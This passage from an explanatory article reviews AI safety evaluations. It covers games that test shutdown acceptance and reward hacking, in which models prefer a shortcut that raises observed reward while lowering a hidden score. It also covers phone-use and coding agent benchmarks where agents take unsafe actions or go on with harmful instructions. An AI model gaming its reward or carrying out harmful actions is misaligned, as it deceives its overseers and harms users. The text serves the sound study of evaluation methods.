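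An agent's written reasoning doesn't always match the computation behind its move, so it would be useful to check by moving the tile a few steps off the route. An agent that merely accepts shutdown would then walk past the tile, while one that collects items would detour to step on it.

The supervisor game may contain the opposite error. Taking a shortcut loses points only when a supervisor is present, but it always lowers the hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao call the gap between the two scores reward hacking. But all four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, and a model that didn't know what the supervisor's symbol meant would produce the same gap. In a boat-racing game, misunderstanding explained part of the failure. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0, though the Thinking model reached 48.4 without being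 told.

Further training on the observed reward did not reliably fix such problems. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) on four of the games. All sizes improved in the lava world, but in the supervisor game the largest model earned about 40 points of observed reward and only about 25 of hidden reward. Training on the observed reward can't correct a misunderstanding that still scores well, because the reward depends on what the agent does.

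### Harmless because it can't act

Agents that operate real software can also look safe by accident. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 700 moments from real phone use at which the next tap could do harm, such as a payment screen that appears when the user only asked for a song. They sorted each agent's next action into safe, unsafe or neither. One agent, AutoGLM 9B, avoided the unsafe action in 90.5% of the cases they could score automatically, but it took the safe action in only 19.0%. In the remaining 71.5%, it did something irrelevant, such as tapping elsewhere on the screen.

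When the researchers withheld the screenshots in a 200-case test, the agents looked safer because they took more irrelevant actions. The average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, while the rate of irrelevant actions rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, found a higher rate of harm in a more capable model. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed through incapability in 13.8% of tasks, compared with 26.1% for the older DeepSeek-V3, but its rate of harm was 79.6%, compared with 72.4% for the older model.

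Tang and colleagues therefore also report how often an agent chose safely when it did something relevant:

conditional safety = safe actions / (safe actions + unsafe actions)

This removes the credit for doing nothing, but the score still depends on the mix of cases. The agent MobileAgent 3.5 scored 31.4% overall but 80.0% on the 102 cases in which the safe and unsafe actions were both taps at clearly separate points on the screen. The full set also included many harmful instructions that an agent should have refused, and MobileAgent 3.5 usually carried on with the task in those cases.
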